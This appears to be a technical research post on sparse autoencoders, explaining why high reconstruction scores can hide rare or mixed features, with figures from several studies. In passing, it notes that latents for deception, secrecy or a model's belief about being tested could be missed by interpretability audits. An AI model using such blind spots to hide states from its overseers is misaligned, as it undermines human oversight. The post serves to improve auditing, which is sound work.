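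An SAE on the small language model GPT-2, with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, can encode each token's activation in 1,405 bits, using 7 bits for each value. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

Their criterion is to choose the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet a given error limit. This rules out some dictionaries that L0 would favor. At the extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible context has an L0 of 1, the lowest possible, but needs 13,993 bits per token. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits from the dataset.

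Minimizing description length also discourages some needless splitting. Two features A and B that sometimes occur together could have one latent each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Using three latents always gives a lower L0, but it gives a shorter description only if A and B occur together often enough.

None of this protects a rare feature, because the error limit is still an average. If an SAE's error is below the limit, removing a rare enough latent shortens the description slightly and keeps the error within the limit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) uses a measure with a similar problem. It estimates how many features a network effectively uses from the entropy of the latents' shares of total activity. With 1,000 equally active latents, the estimate is 1,000. Adding a latent for one more feature, with a millionth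 of the total activity, raises the estimate by only about 0.008.

### The trade-off with mixed concepts

A feature that survives compression may still share a latent with other features, which makes that latent polysemantic. Mencattini and colleagues add polysemanticity as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion. They measure it by averaging 1 − cos² of the angle between each latent's direction and the nearest true concept. A latent that points along a single concept scores 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores ½.

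Their most general result is that a stricter limit on mixing can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion, and may raise them. This holds for any data, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. To calculate the size of any increase, they use their simplified model of perpendicular, all-or-nothing concepts and also assume that each latent is a plain sum of one or more concepts.

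In that model, SAEs with no mixing obey a conservation law:

D + R = E‖c‖₀

Here c is a list of zeros and ones recording which concepts are active, and E‖c‖₀ is the average number of ones. An unmixed SAE's L0 and squared error add up to this average because each active concept either appears in the reconstruction, adding one to the number of active latents, or is missing, adding one to the squared error. If an average of 20 concepts are active per token and the SAE has an L0 of 15, its error must be 5, whichever concepts are missing. Dropping a concept that occurs once in a million tokens changes L0 to 14.999999 and the error to 5.000001. On a plot of sparsity against error, an SAE with a latent for this concept and one without it would be at almost the same point.

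Mixing concepts in one latent can give lower error than following this law when the concepts occur together. Mencattini and colleagues compare two ways to represent three concepts, i, j and k, with two latents. The unmixed pair has one latent for j and one for k, while the mixed pair replaces the latent for j with one for "i and j together". If both latents can be active at once, the mixed pair has lower error exactly when j occurs with i more often than without it.

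Suppose i is deception and j is secrecy, each active on 1% of tokens and both together on 0.8%, while k is more common. The unmixed dictionary misses deception entirely, for an error of 0.01. The mixed one misses only the tokens where deception or secrecy occurs alone, for an error of 0.004, and its L0 is slightly lower. The mixed dictionary is the better SAE by both standard measures, but it has no latent for deception or secrecy and does not respond when the model represents either one alone.

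A very rare concept is less likely to be combined with another in a mixed latent. In this example, the best dictionary includes the mixed latent only if i is present on more than half of the tokens where j is. If j is much more common than i, that cannot happen, and the best dictionary omits i instead.

Mencattini and colleagues also used their theory to test nine existing metrics of SAE interpretability. They compared pairs of SAEs trained on Gemma, a family of open models from Google, in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both L0 and error. A metric that tracks mixing should generally indicate more mixing in that SAE. For TopK SAEs, a metric based on a language model's explanations contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only two of the nine metrics agreed with the prediction even weakly, one that measures how well a few latents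 can identify known concepts and one that measures splitting.

That result is weaker than it looks. The theorem concerns the best SAE at each combination of rate and distortion, but a badly trained SAE can be worse than another on rate, distortion and mixing at once. In that case, even a perfect metric would give the "wrong" result. Mencattini and colleagues present the test as evidence that current metrics are misaligned with the theory, not as a measurement of interpretability.

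### A correct dictionary can score worse

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show directly that better reconstruction can mean worse latents. They generated artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features with correlated activity, of which 11 were active on average. Because they knew the true features, they could build an SAE with the right dictionary and compare it with trained ones.

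An SAE trained with an average of 11 active latents recovered the true features. An SAE trained with an average of only 5 blended correlated features into its latents, so that each active latent could account for part of several features at once. This gave it a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error would discard the correct dictionary.

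Better optimization would not prevent this mixing of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, a small change toward mixing always lowers the error of the correct dictionary, so training moves away from that dictionary even if it starts there. Latents also mix in negative amounts of features that rarely occur with their main feature. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

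They find mixing even when correlations are small, whereas in Mencattini and colleagues' example two concepts had to occur together often. The results probably differ because Mencattini and colleagues let a latent include a concept only fully or not at all, so it can't include a small amount of a second concept.

How far this applies to real models is harder to say, because nobody knows their true L0 or whether there is a single one. In SAEs trained on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, latents identified labeled concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that most are too sparse. They suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents were active too often and others not often enough, so a single L0 may not suit every feature.

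In the artificial data, setting L0 too low damaged the latents for common features most, and even the rarest feature was active on 5% of tokens. Raising L0 might therefore separate concepts that an SAE has blended, but it would not by itself create a latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens.

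## When a few large directions dominate the score

A single direction with enormous variance can make all other features too small to affect a reconstruction score, even features that fire often. Many language models have such a direction.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have activations hundreds or thousands of times longer than the rest. These massive activations usually occur on some delimiters and on the first token of a text, which is often a special start marker. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracked the length of the first token's activation through the layers of six models. The length rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers and always at the same layer in a given model, whatever the text.

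*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. These blocks strongly amplify activations that point in a particular trigger direction. Later layers add to the residual stream, so the huge values last through the middle of the model. These values also seem to be useful to attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens and often give most of their attention to the tokens that have them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret this as a way for a head to contribute almost nothing, since there is very little to bring in from those tokens.

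A rare component can dominate the total variance if it is large enough. A component of length a that appears along one direction on a fraction p of tokens adds p(1 − p)a² to the variance. If 1% of tokens have an extra component of length 100, and the activations otherwise have a total variance of 1, the extra component adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, so that one direction accounts for 99% of the variance.

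Statisticians call the direction along which data vary most the first principal component, or PC1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive activation makes one direction dominate. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the squared lengths of the other activations, and α the share of R that lies along the massive activation's direction. That direction accounts for M + αR of the total M + R, and the best single direction accounts for at least as much. If M is 99 times R, the best direction accounts for at least 99% of the total.

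They also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by preventing the first layer's feed-forward block from adding anything to the first token. The token's activation then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the activations stayed spread over many more directions. Their theorem concerns total squared length, because they do not subtract the mean. Delisle and Tan subtract it and still find that the first principal component accounts for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied.

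### Splitting the score

Delisle and Tan studied ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained TopK SAEs on the output of each model's middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four latents per activation dimension, and at most 64 could be active on a token. They trained most of the SAEs several times from different random starting points.

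An error along PC1 is perpendicular to an error outside it, so their squares add up. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained splits into two parts:

total FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU outside PC1)

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", and the FVU outside PC1 "content FVU". Their SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. Dropping that term leaves

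content FVU ÷ total FVU ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

The content error is twice the error implied by the reported score if PC1 holds half of the variance, and 100 times the implied error if PC1 holds 99%. Delisle and Tan checked the approximation in nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content variance left unexplained | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
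|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Checking the Qwen factor requires unrounded figures. PC1's share is 99.888%, so 1/(1 − w₁) is 1/0.00112, or about 893. The measured FVUs are 0.32978 for content and 0.000370 in total, a ratio of about 891. Dividing the rounded values, 33% and 0.04%, would give only 825.

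Qwen has the highest variance explained of the nine models and also the largest share of content left out. A reconstruction that got PC1 exactly right and returned the mean in every other direction would score 99.888%. The trained dictionary scores 99.963%, and that difference of 0.075 percentage points represents everything it has learned about content. The dictionary could completely miss a feature holding 30% of the content variance and still get this score.

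The dictionary still recovers more of Qwen's content than principal components do at the same budget of 64 numbers per token. On the same data, the SAE leaves 32% of the content variance unexplained, while reconstructing the content from its next 64 principal components leaves 59%. The missing content isn't confined to a few strange tokens. When Delisle and Tan scored Qwen SAEs only on tokens of ordinary length, the dictionaries explained 98.6% of the variance but still left out 28% of the content.

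A content score removes the distortion caused by PC1, but it is still an average, so it can also hide a rare feature. The unexplained third of Qwen's content could be noise, structure an auditor would want to find, or a mix of the two.

### Removing PC1 before training

PC1 also affects which latents researchers look at first. A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 with one latent pointing along it, or with several that point partly sideways if the sideways parts cancel. Both give zero error, and TopK has no penalty on activation size that would favor the single latent. Different training runs therefore settle on different latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each of their dictionaries has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the active latents.

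Deleting one tile breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so tiles rank highest when researchers order latents by the damage from deleting them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An auditor who started at the top of this ranking would mostly be studying latents that depend on the random starting point of training.

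This does not show up in the reconstruction score. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation size in GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and content error changed by less than 1%.

Their main remedy is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction before returning it to the model. They call this a bypass. In the models with unstable rankings, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% with the bypass.

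The unexplained content in Qwen fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, a reduction of about a third. In the other eight models measured, the reduction was only 0.8% to 4.9%. The bypass adds one number per token, but an SAE with 63 active latents plus PC1 kept 99.4% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models. It also reduced the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation by up to 44%.

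Standard SAEs use much of their capacity to represent the first principal component (PC1). On massive-activation tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1. These tokens make up less than 2% of Qwen's text but accounted for about two thirds of its improvement, so the gain on ordinary text was smaller than the overall figure.

After the bypass, 11% to 28% of the content variance remained unexplained, depending on the model. Classifiers that used 20 latents to detect sentiment, topic or emotion in text had nearly the same average accuracy with and without the bypass. The difference was less than one percentage point in every model tested, and even in Qwen accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. These concepts are common and easy to detect, so the test doesn't show what happened to rarer ones, but a large improvement in content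 reconstruction evidently doesn't always make concepts easier to find.

### Where the gap is small

The share of variance held by the first principal component (PC1) depends on the model, the layer and the treatment of the first token. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds over 90% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% because massive activations also occur at later positions.

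Most of the public dictionaries Delisle and Tan checked also do much better than their own standard SAEs. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the median content error is only 2% to 5% larger than the total error, although it is 56% larger at one Gemma layer. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total error. For Qwen Scope, it is 99 times the total error on all tokens, but only about 3% larger at the early and middle layers without the 0.8% of tokens that have extreme activations. Qwen Scope's developers had removed such tokens from its training data.

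Preprocessing explains much of this. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to the same length, so a massive activation counts no more than any other. For one of these dictionaries, the ratio of content error to total error is 1.03 after rescaling and 10.9 in the original activations.

The score even depends on the length of the test passages. On passages of 128 tokens, a released Pythia-160M dictionary explains 97.6% of the variance and misses 19.4% of the content. On passages of 2,049 tokens, where first tokens are a much smaller share of the text, it explains only 88.1% of the variance but misses slightly less of the content, 17.8%. A researcher who compared only the explained variance would see the unexplained share rise from 2.4% to 11.9% and conclude that the dictionary had become about five times worse.

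So a low score can be more informative than a high one. The Llama Scope dictionaries explain only 58–68% of the total variance, but they explain almost the same share of the content.

### Concept directions in the low-variance tail

All other directions look small next to PC1, but that doesn't show whether meaningful concepts lie in particularly small ones. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports that they do, in 17 models and for 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female terms, countries and their capitals, or verbs in different tenses.

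Each concept's direction was the average difference between the model's final-layer activations on the two words of each pair. Perpendicular directions were then ranked from most variance to least. On average, half of a concept direction's squared length lay in the lowest-ranked directions, which together held 7.4% of the variance. For random directions, the corresponding share of the variance was 24.2%.

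The variance in this comparison comes from the unembedding matrix, not from activations. That matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary and converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. A direction has low variance here if the vocabulary vectors differ little along it. The activations could still vary a lot along the same direction, in which case training on squared error would strongly push an SAE to reconstruct it. The result therefore doesn't show that SAEs neglect concept directions. Testing that would require repeating the analysis with the variance of the activations at the layer where the SAE operates.

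The pattern also varies across the 17 models. In two small Llama models, the concept directions were about as far into the tail as random ones, and in OLMoE they were less far. Acharya and colleagues also use a second measure, which is negative when a direction leans toward the tail. It is negative for concept directions in all 17 models, but also for random directions, for which it averages −0.16 to −0.21 across the Qwen models. This is because a random direction spreads its length evenly across the list, while the variance is concentrated at the top.

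This matters for their check on the method. Subtracting paired words can cancel large components that the words share, which would push the difference into the tail whatever the concept. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with linear probes and SAE latents. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185, hardly different from −0.175 for random directions, while the subtraction method scored −0.272. The training of these probes favors large directions, so the check is a strict one. Latents from SAEs on Gemma and Llama models scored −0.19 to −0.28. I'd take

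 the lean toward the tail to be real in many models but smaller than the subtraction method suggests.

Acharya and colleagues tested ordinary linguistic concepts and gave the models words in isolation. They say that abstract concepts such as honesty or planning remain untested. Their results don't show that deception or awareness of being tested lies in the tail.

They also trained classifiers to identify parts of speech, using either the top or the bottom tenth of the directions. In eight models, the top tenth held 26–40% of the variance and the bottom tenth only 1.5–2.6%. Classifiers using the top tenth were more accurate in six models, but by at most 5.2 percentage points, and those using the bottom tenth were slightly more accurate in the other two, both Qwen models. Directions with very little of this variance carried nearly as much grammatical information as those with the most.

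### Whitening

If variance is a poor guide to information, we can equalize it by whitening the activations. Whitening subtracts the mean from each activation, rotates the result onto the principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. This division rescales the errors too, so minimizing squared error on whitened data gives the most weight to the directions that had the least variance before whitening.

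In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They tested concept detection on 35 tasks by measuring how accurately a classifier could answer yes-or-no questions about a text from a single latent.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy from one latent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.3% | 75.7% |
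| ReLU with whitening | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| TopK | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| TopK with whitening | 79.4% | 80.9% |

Whitening improved concept detection in both types of SAE but made reconstruction worse. The reason detection improved is less clear. Sarawatula and Klindt write that their method weights all directions equally, but they also describe undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, which would restore the directions' original weights in that loss. In that case, the benefit would have to come from finding latents and penalizing their activity in whitened coordinates.

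They also report large gains for ReLU SAEs on two measures of how well latents separate concepts, but these gains deserve less trust because Shi and colleagues describe an audit that recommends against both measures. On one of them, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above a dictionary built from true features with exactly correct activations.

Delisle and Tan also tried whitening on Qwen, which reduced content error by 39% but raised total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Before dividing, their version adds to each variance a constant equal to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. The variance of all Qwen's content together is only about eleven times this constant, so at most about eleven of the other 3,583 directions can have a variance above it. Whitening therefore mostly shrank PC1 and barely changed the proportions among the small directions, which probably explains why it reduced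 content error about as much as the bypass did. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed content error by less than 2%.

### Low variance is not a sign of importance

A component that holds little of the variance can have most of the effect on a model's output, although this doesn't mean that small directions matter more in general. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into directions that strongly influence the model's output and the remainder. The influential directions held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

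But the researchers selected that part for its influence on the output, not for its size. The experiment shows that a small component can be important, but not how often small components are. In Qwen, every direction except PC1 is small relative to the total variance, so knowing that a direction is small does little to help identify the important ones.

Large directions also vary in how much they matter and for what. Replacing Qwen's PC1 component with its average value raised the next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to a random direction raised it by less than 0.01. Yet removing PC1 barely changed the accuracy of probes for sentiment, topic and emotion, which was 86.2% with it and 86.3% without it. Shi and colleagues describe another case, in which the largest direction at one point in a model had no effect on behavior after the first token, although an SAE used 593 latents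 for it.

Some small directions are noise. If a network added tiny random numbers along a direction that no later layer used, that direction would have low variance and no importance, yet whitening would weight it as heavily as a faint but crucial feature. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that their whitened SAEs may use part of their capacity on such directions. Acharya and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the smallest components of a model's weight matrices improved its reasoning. They take this as support for their view that meaning often lies in the tail, but the result fits at least as well with some of the tail being noise.

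## Whether the learned dictionary contains the rare features

Omitting a rare feature adds little to an SAE's squared error, so a trained dictionary may lack some of them. Nobody can count how many are missing for a language model, because its true features are unknown. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on synthetic activations, built from features and firing rates they choose, and count how many of those features have a latent.

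### Counting recovered features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so neither the size nor the sparsity of the dictionary prevented an SAE from recovering the features.

The comparison covered four types of SAE, including TopK and JumpReLU. A BatchTopK SAE applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and its first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

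In the more realistic of two experiments, the features' firing rates ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half for only about 0.7%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarest 1,600 of the 3,200 features and lose less than one percentage point of variance explained. Variance explained also didn't show which SAE was best, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others.

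In the second experiment, each of the 3,200 features fired equally often, on one activation in 160. The JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3), while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

TopK's success shows that an SAE could learn the correct dictionary from this data, so the other three failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit of 20 latents on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. Rarity can't explain the three failures, since all features were equally common. TopK's fall from 99.9% to 43% is probably mostly due to rarity, because the average number of active features was the same in both experiments and only the spread of the rates changed.

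### Near-perfect reconstruction without the features

The gap between reconstruction and recovery can be even wider. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature fired on one activation in 32, but in most settings some could fire only together with a partner, which lowered their rate to one in 1,024. He trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, using 20 random starting points in each of ten settings. The SAEs explained more than 99.8% of the variance.

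To fully recover the dictionary, an SAE needed a separate latent for each of the 256 features, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the latent's direction and the feature's. None of the 200 SAEs did this. In the best setting, an average of 3.6% of the features had such a latent. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. He also trained 3,300 SAEs across 165 settings with a more common optimization method. None of those recovered the dictionary either, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to represent every feature separately.

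These SAEs were hardly sparse, though. In each of the ten settings, more than 64 latents were active on average, while the true number of active features was at most eight. Since 64 independent directions can build any vector in a 64-dimensional space, near-perfect reconstruction was easy to achieve. The true L0 of a real model is unknown, but an L0 larger than the number of dimensions would be an obvious warning. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had an L0 below 300 and explained far less of the variance, so their case is probably different.

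The experiment also provides little evidence about rarity. Most of the features were fairly common, and the settings that made some of them rarer also tied them to a partner, so the results can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the pairing. Plascencia tested only the L1 version, which later designs were meant to improve on.

### How far the synthetic results carry over

Real features are presumably not random directions that fire independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, but their data may already be too hard because its features are so crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbor averages about 0.35. The average is about 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who estimate that a billion features would cause similar crowding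 in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with firing rates from 40% down to 0.05%. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies where one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features cannot have one of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs fewer latents than there are features because they expect the same to be true of any SAE trained on a real model.

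They scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines how often the latent is right when it fires with what fraction of the feature's occurrences it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labeled examples averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs used it less effectively than the probes did.

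Reconstruction was a poor guide to which SAE had the best latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but explained relatively little variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had poor latents. Packing the features into fewer dimensions increased the variance that matching pursuit SAEs explained but worsened their recovery of the features.

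However, Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on the same benchmark and found that, at an L0 of 20, the types that explained more variance also recovered the features better. TopK was first on both measures and Matryoshka was last. The two studies trained their SAEs differently and averaged recovery in different ways, which may be why they disagree about Matryoshka.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their features are linear by construction, that the correlations are simplified, and that nobody knows how many features to include. They present the benchmark as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. That seems fair, but I wouldn't expect figures like 7–9% to carry over to language models, since they change so much with the data and the type of SAE. Still, one synthetic counterexample is enough to refute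 the claim that a good reconstruction score guarantees recovery of the features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real models, researchers judge latents by indirect tests, such as whether people or language models can interpret them. Korznikov and colleagues examined what these tests measure by training SAEs with one part fixed at random values. If such an SAE scores about as well as a normal one, a good score isn't evidence that training found the model's features.

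Training was restricted in three ways. The first kept the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest. The second let each direction move, but only while it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third kept the encoder's weights random, which largely fixes which inputs activate each latent.

For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the results were as follows:

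| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy from one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Directions near their random start | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

The accuracy column comes from sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession, a sentiment or a programming language. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still writing that Parisians speak French.

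Korznikov and colleagues also tested how interpretable the latents were. One language model described a latent based on text that activated it, and another used the description to predict whether new text would activate the latent. Predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one whose directions stayed near their random start.

Passing these tests therefore doesn't prove that a latent matches a feature of the model. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a common concept by chance. The tests are even less useful for rare features, because they cover ordinary concepts with plenty of examples.

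Training does help. Across 30 comparisons in two models, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance than the random ones every time, and it did significantly better in 21 of the 30 on probing and 20 on editing. Variance explained separated the trained SAE from the random ones more clearly than the other tests did, so it does reflect learned structure, though the most frequent features could supply most of that structure.

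The handicaps are also milder than they sound. An SAE with random directions still has a trained encoder, so its latents can learn to fire on the right text. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers that maximum to about 0.31. The variance explained fell to 69.1%, but probing accuracy fell only to 63.7% and the editing score only to 0.681, so the weakness of these tests doesn't depend on the looser limit.

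TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not reappear in these experiments. Its handicapped versions stayed close to the fully trained one, as did those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was probably an artifact of the simplified data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested sparse probing on 35 SAEs trained on the synthetic benchmark, where the right answer is known. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every SAE identified the more frequent features with over 99% accuracy. Yet the average cosine between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so this test can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

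Chanin also probed for features outside the 4,096 most frequent, which he assumed the dictionaries would mostly lack. Accuracy on these features correlated only weakly with how well an SAE recovered features overall (0.01 to 0.23 for single features). So an SAE that recovers features better overall isn't reliably better at detecting the rare ones it leaves out.

### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

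More direct evidence about rare concepts comes from a real model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though the evidence is from May 2024 and the model is now old. Templeton and colleagues searched their three dictionaries for latents that stood for particular named things. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

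Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers studied what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching the training text for its name. Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once on ten million tokens).

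| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for a 50% chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but lowered the threshold only about 11-fold, because 65% of its latents were dead. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues add that the training text may have to grow in proportion.

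It is partly good news that the largest dictionary probably has a latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, even though losing that latent would barely change the reconstruction score.

But the concepts in this study were easy to look for. Each had a one-word name that appears in the text, whereas an unstated belief about being tested has no such word to search for. It is also unclear whether the SAEs' training or Claude's matters. The SAEs learned from text much like Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAEs was also rare for Claude, which may have represented it less distinctly.

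### Concepts without a latent of their own

The reconstruction could preserve a rare concept through a combination of common latents, even if the concept has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Whether the dictionary contains a rare feature depends on how the model represents the concept. If Claude represents New York City as the sum of those two properties, the dictionary lacks nothing. If the city also has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, no combination of the two latents can reproduce that direction. In intermediate cases, many latents may each contribute a little, as with the refusal direction in the SAE trained on the Pile.

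Korznikov and colleagues considered this objection to their results. If SAEs represent concepts through groups of latents, a fully trained SAE might outperform the handicapped versions when a probe can use several latents. With five latents, it beat the best handicapped version by 3.0% to 7.9%, depending on the model, layer and type of SAE. They read this as evidence against the idea, but the gap was often larger than with one latent, so it could equally be weak support. The test was also limited to small groups of latents and common concepts.

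An auditor with labeled examples of a concept can train a probe to find the right combination of latents, but one who reads through the latents individually, hoping to notice something unexpected, has no such help. If 300 latents are active on a token, they form nearly 45,000 pairs, and the latents in a pair may each have an innocent description that gives no clue to what they mean together. Latents that blend concepts which often occur together make this reading even harder.

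### Choosing the training text

A billion-latent dictionary is one way to capture rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues propose a method that needs less compute: training on text where those concepts appear more often. The concepts then contribute more to the average loss, so even a small dictionary is more likely to include them.

To make what they call a specialized SAE for physics, they began with an ordinary SAE with 16,384 latents for the small model Gemma-2b and a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They searched a large web corpus for similar documents, collected 13.9 million tokens, and continued training the SAE on those. For comparison, they continued training the same SAE on the whole corpus.

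Some SAEs were trained on text found by keyword search, and others on text found by similarity of meaning, using a separate model to turn each document into a vector. On new physics papers, all the SAEs trained on retrieved text disturbed the model's predictions less than the comparison SAE at a similar L0. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when the test text was physics instructions instead of papers. Training for many rounds on the seed text improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, apparently because the SAE had adapted to the format. A similar experiment on toxic text ranked the methods in much the same order.

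They tested for rare concepts indirectly. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose probability its direction raises most, then counted how many of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE's lists included more of these tokens. This suggests it had learned more specialist vocabulary, but a direction can raise the probability of a word without the latent detecting the corresponding concept.

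The researchers also used the SAEs to repair a biased classifier. Its training biographies covered only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender to tell the professions apart. They removed the latents most responsible for this reliance and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. The original classifier scored 24.4% on that group.

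| SAE used for the repair | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
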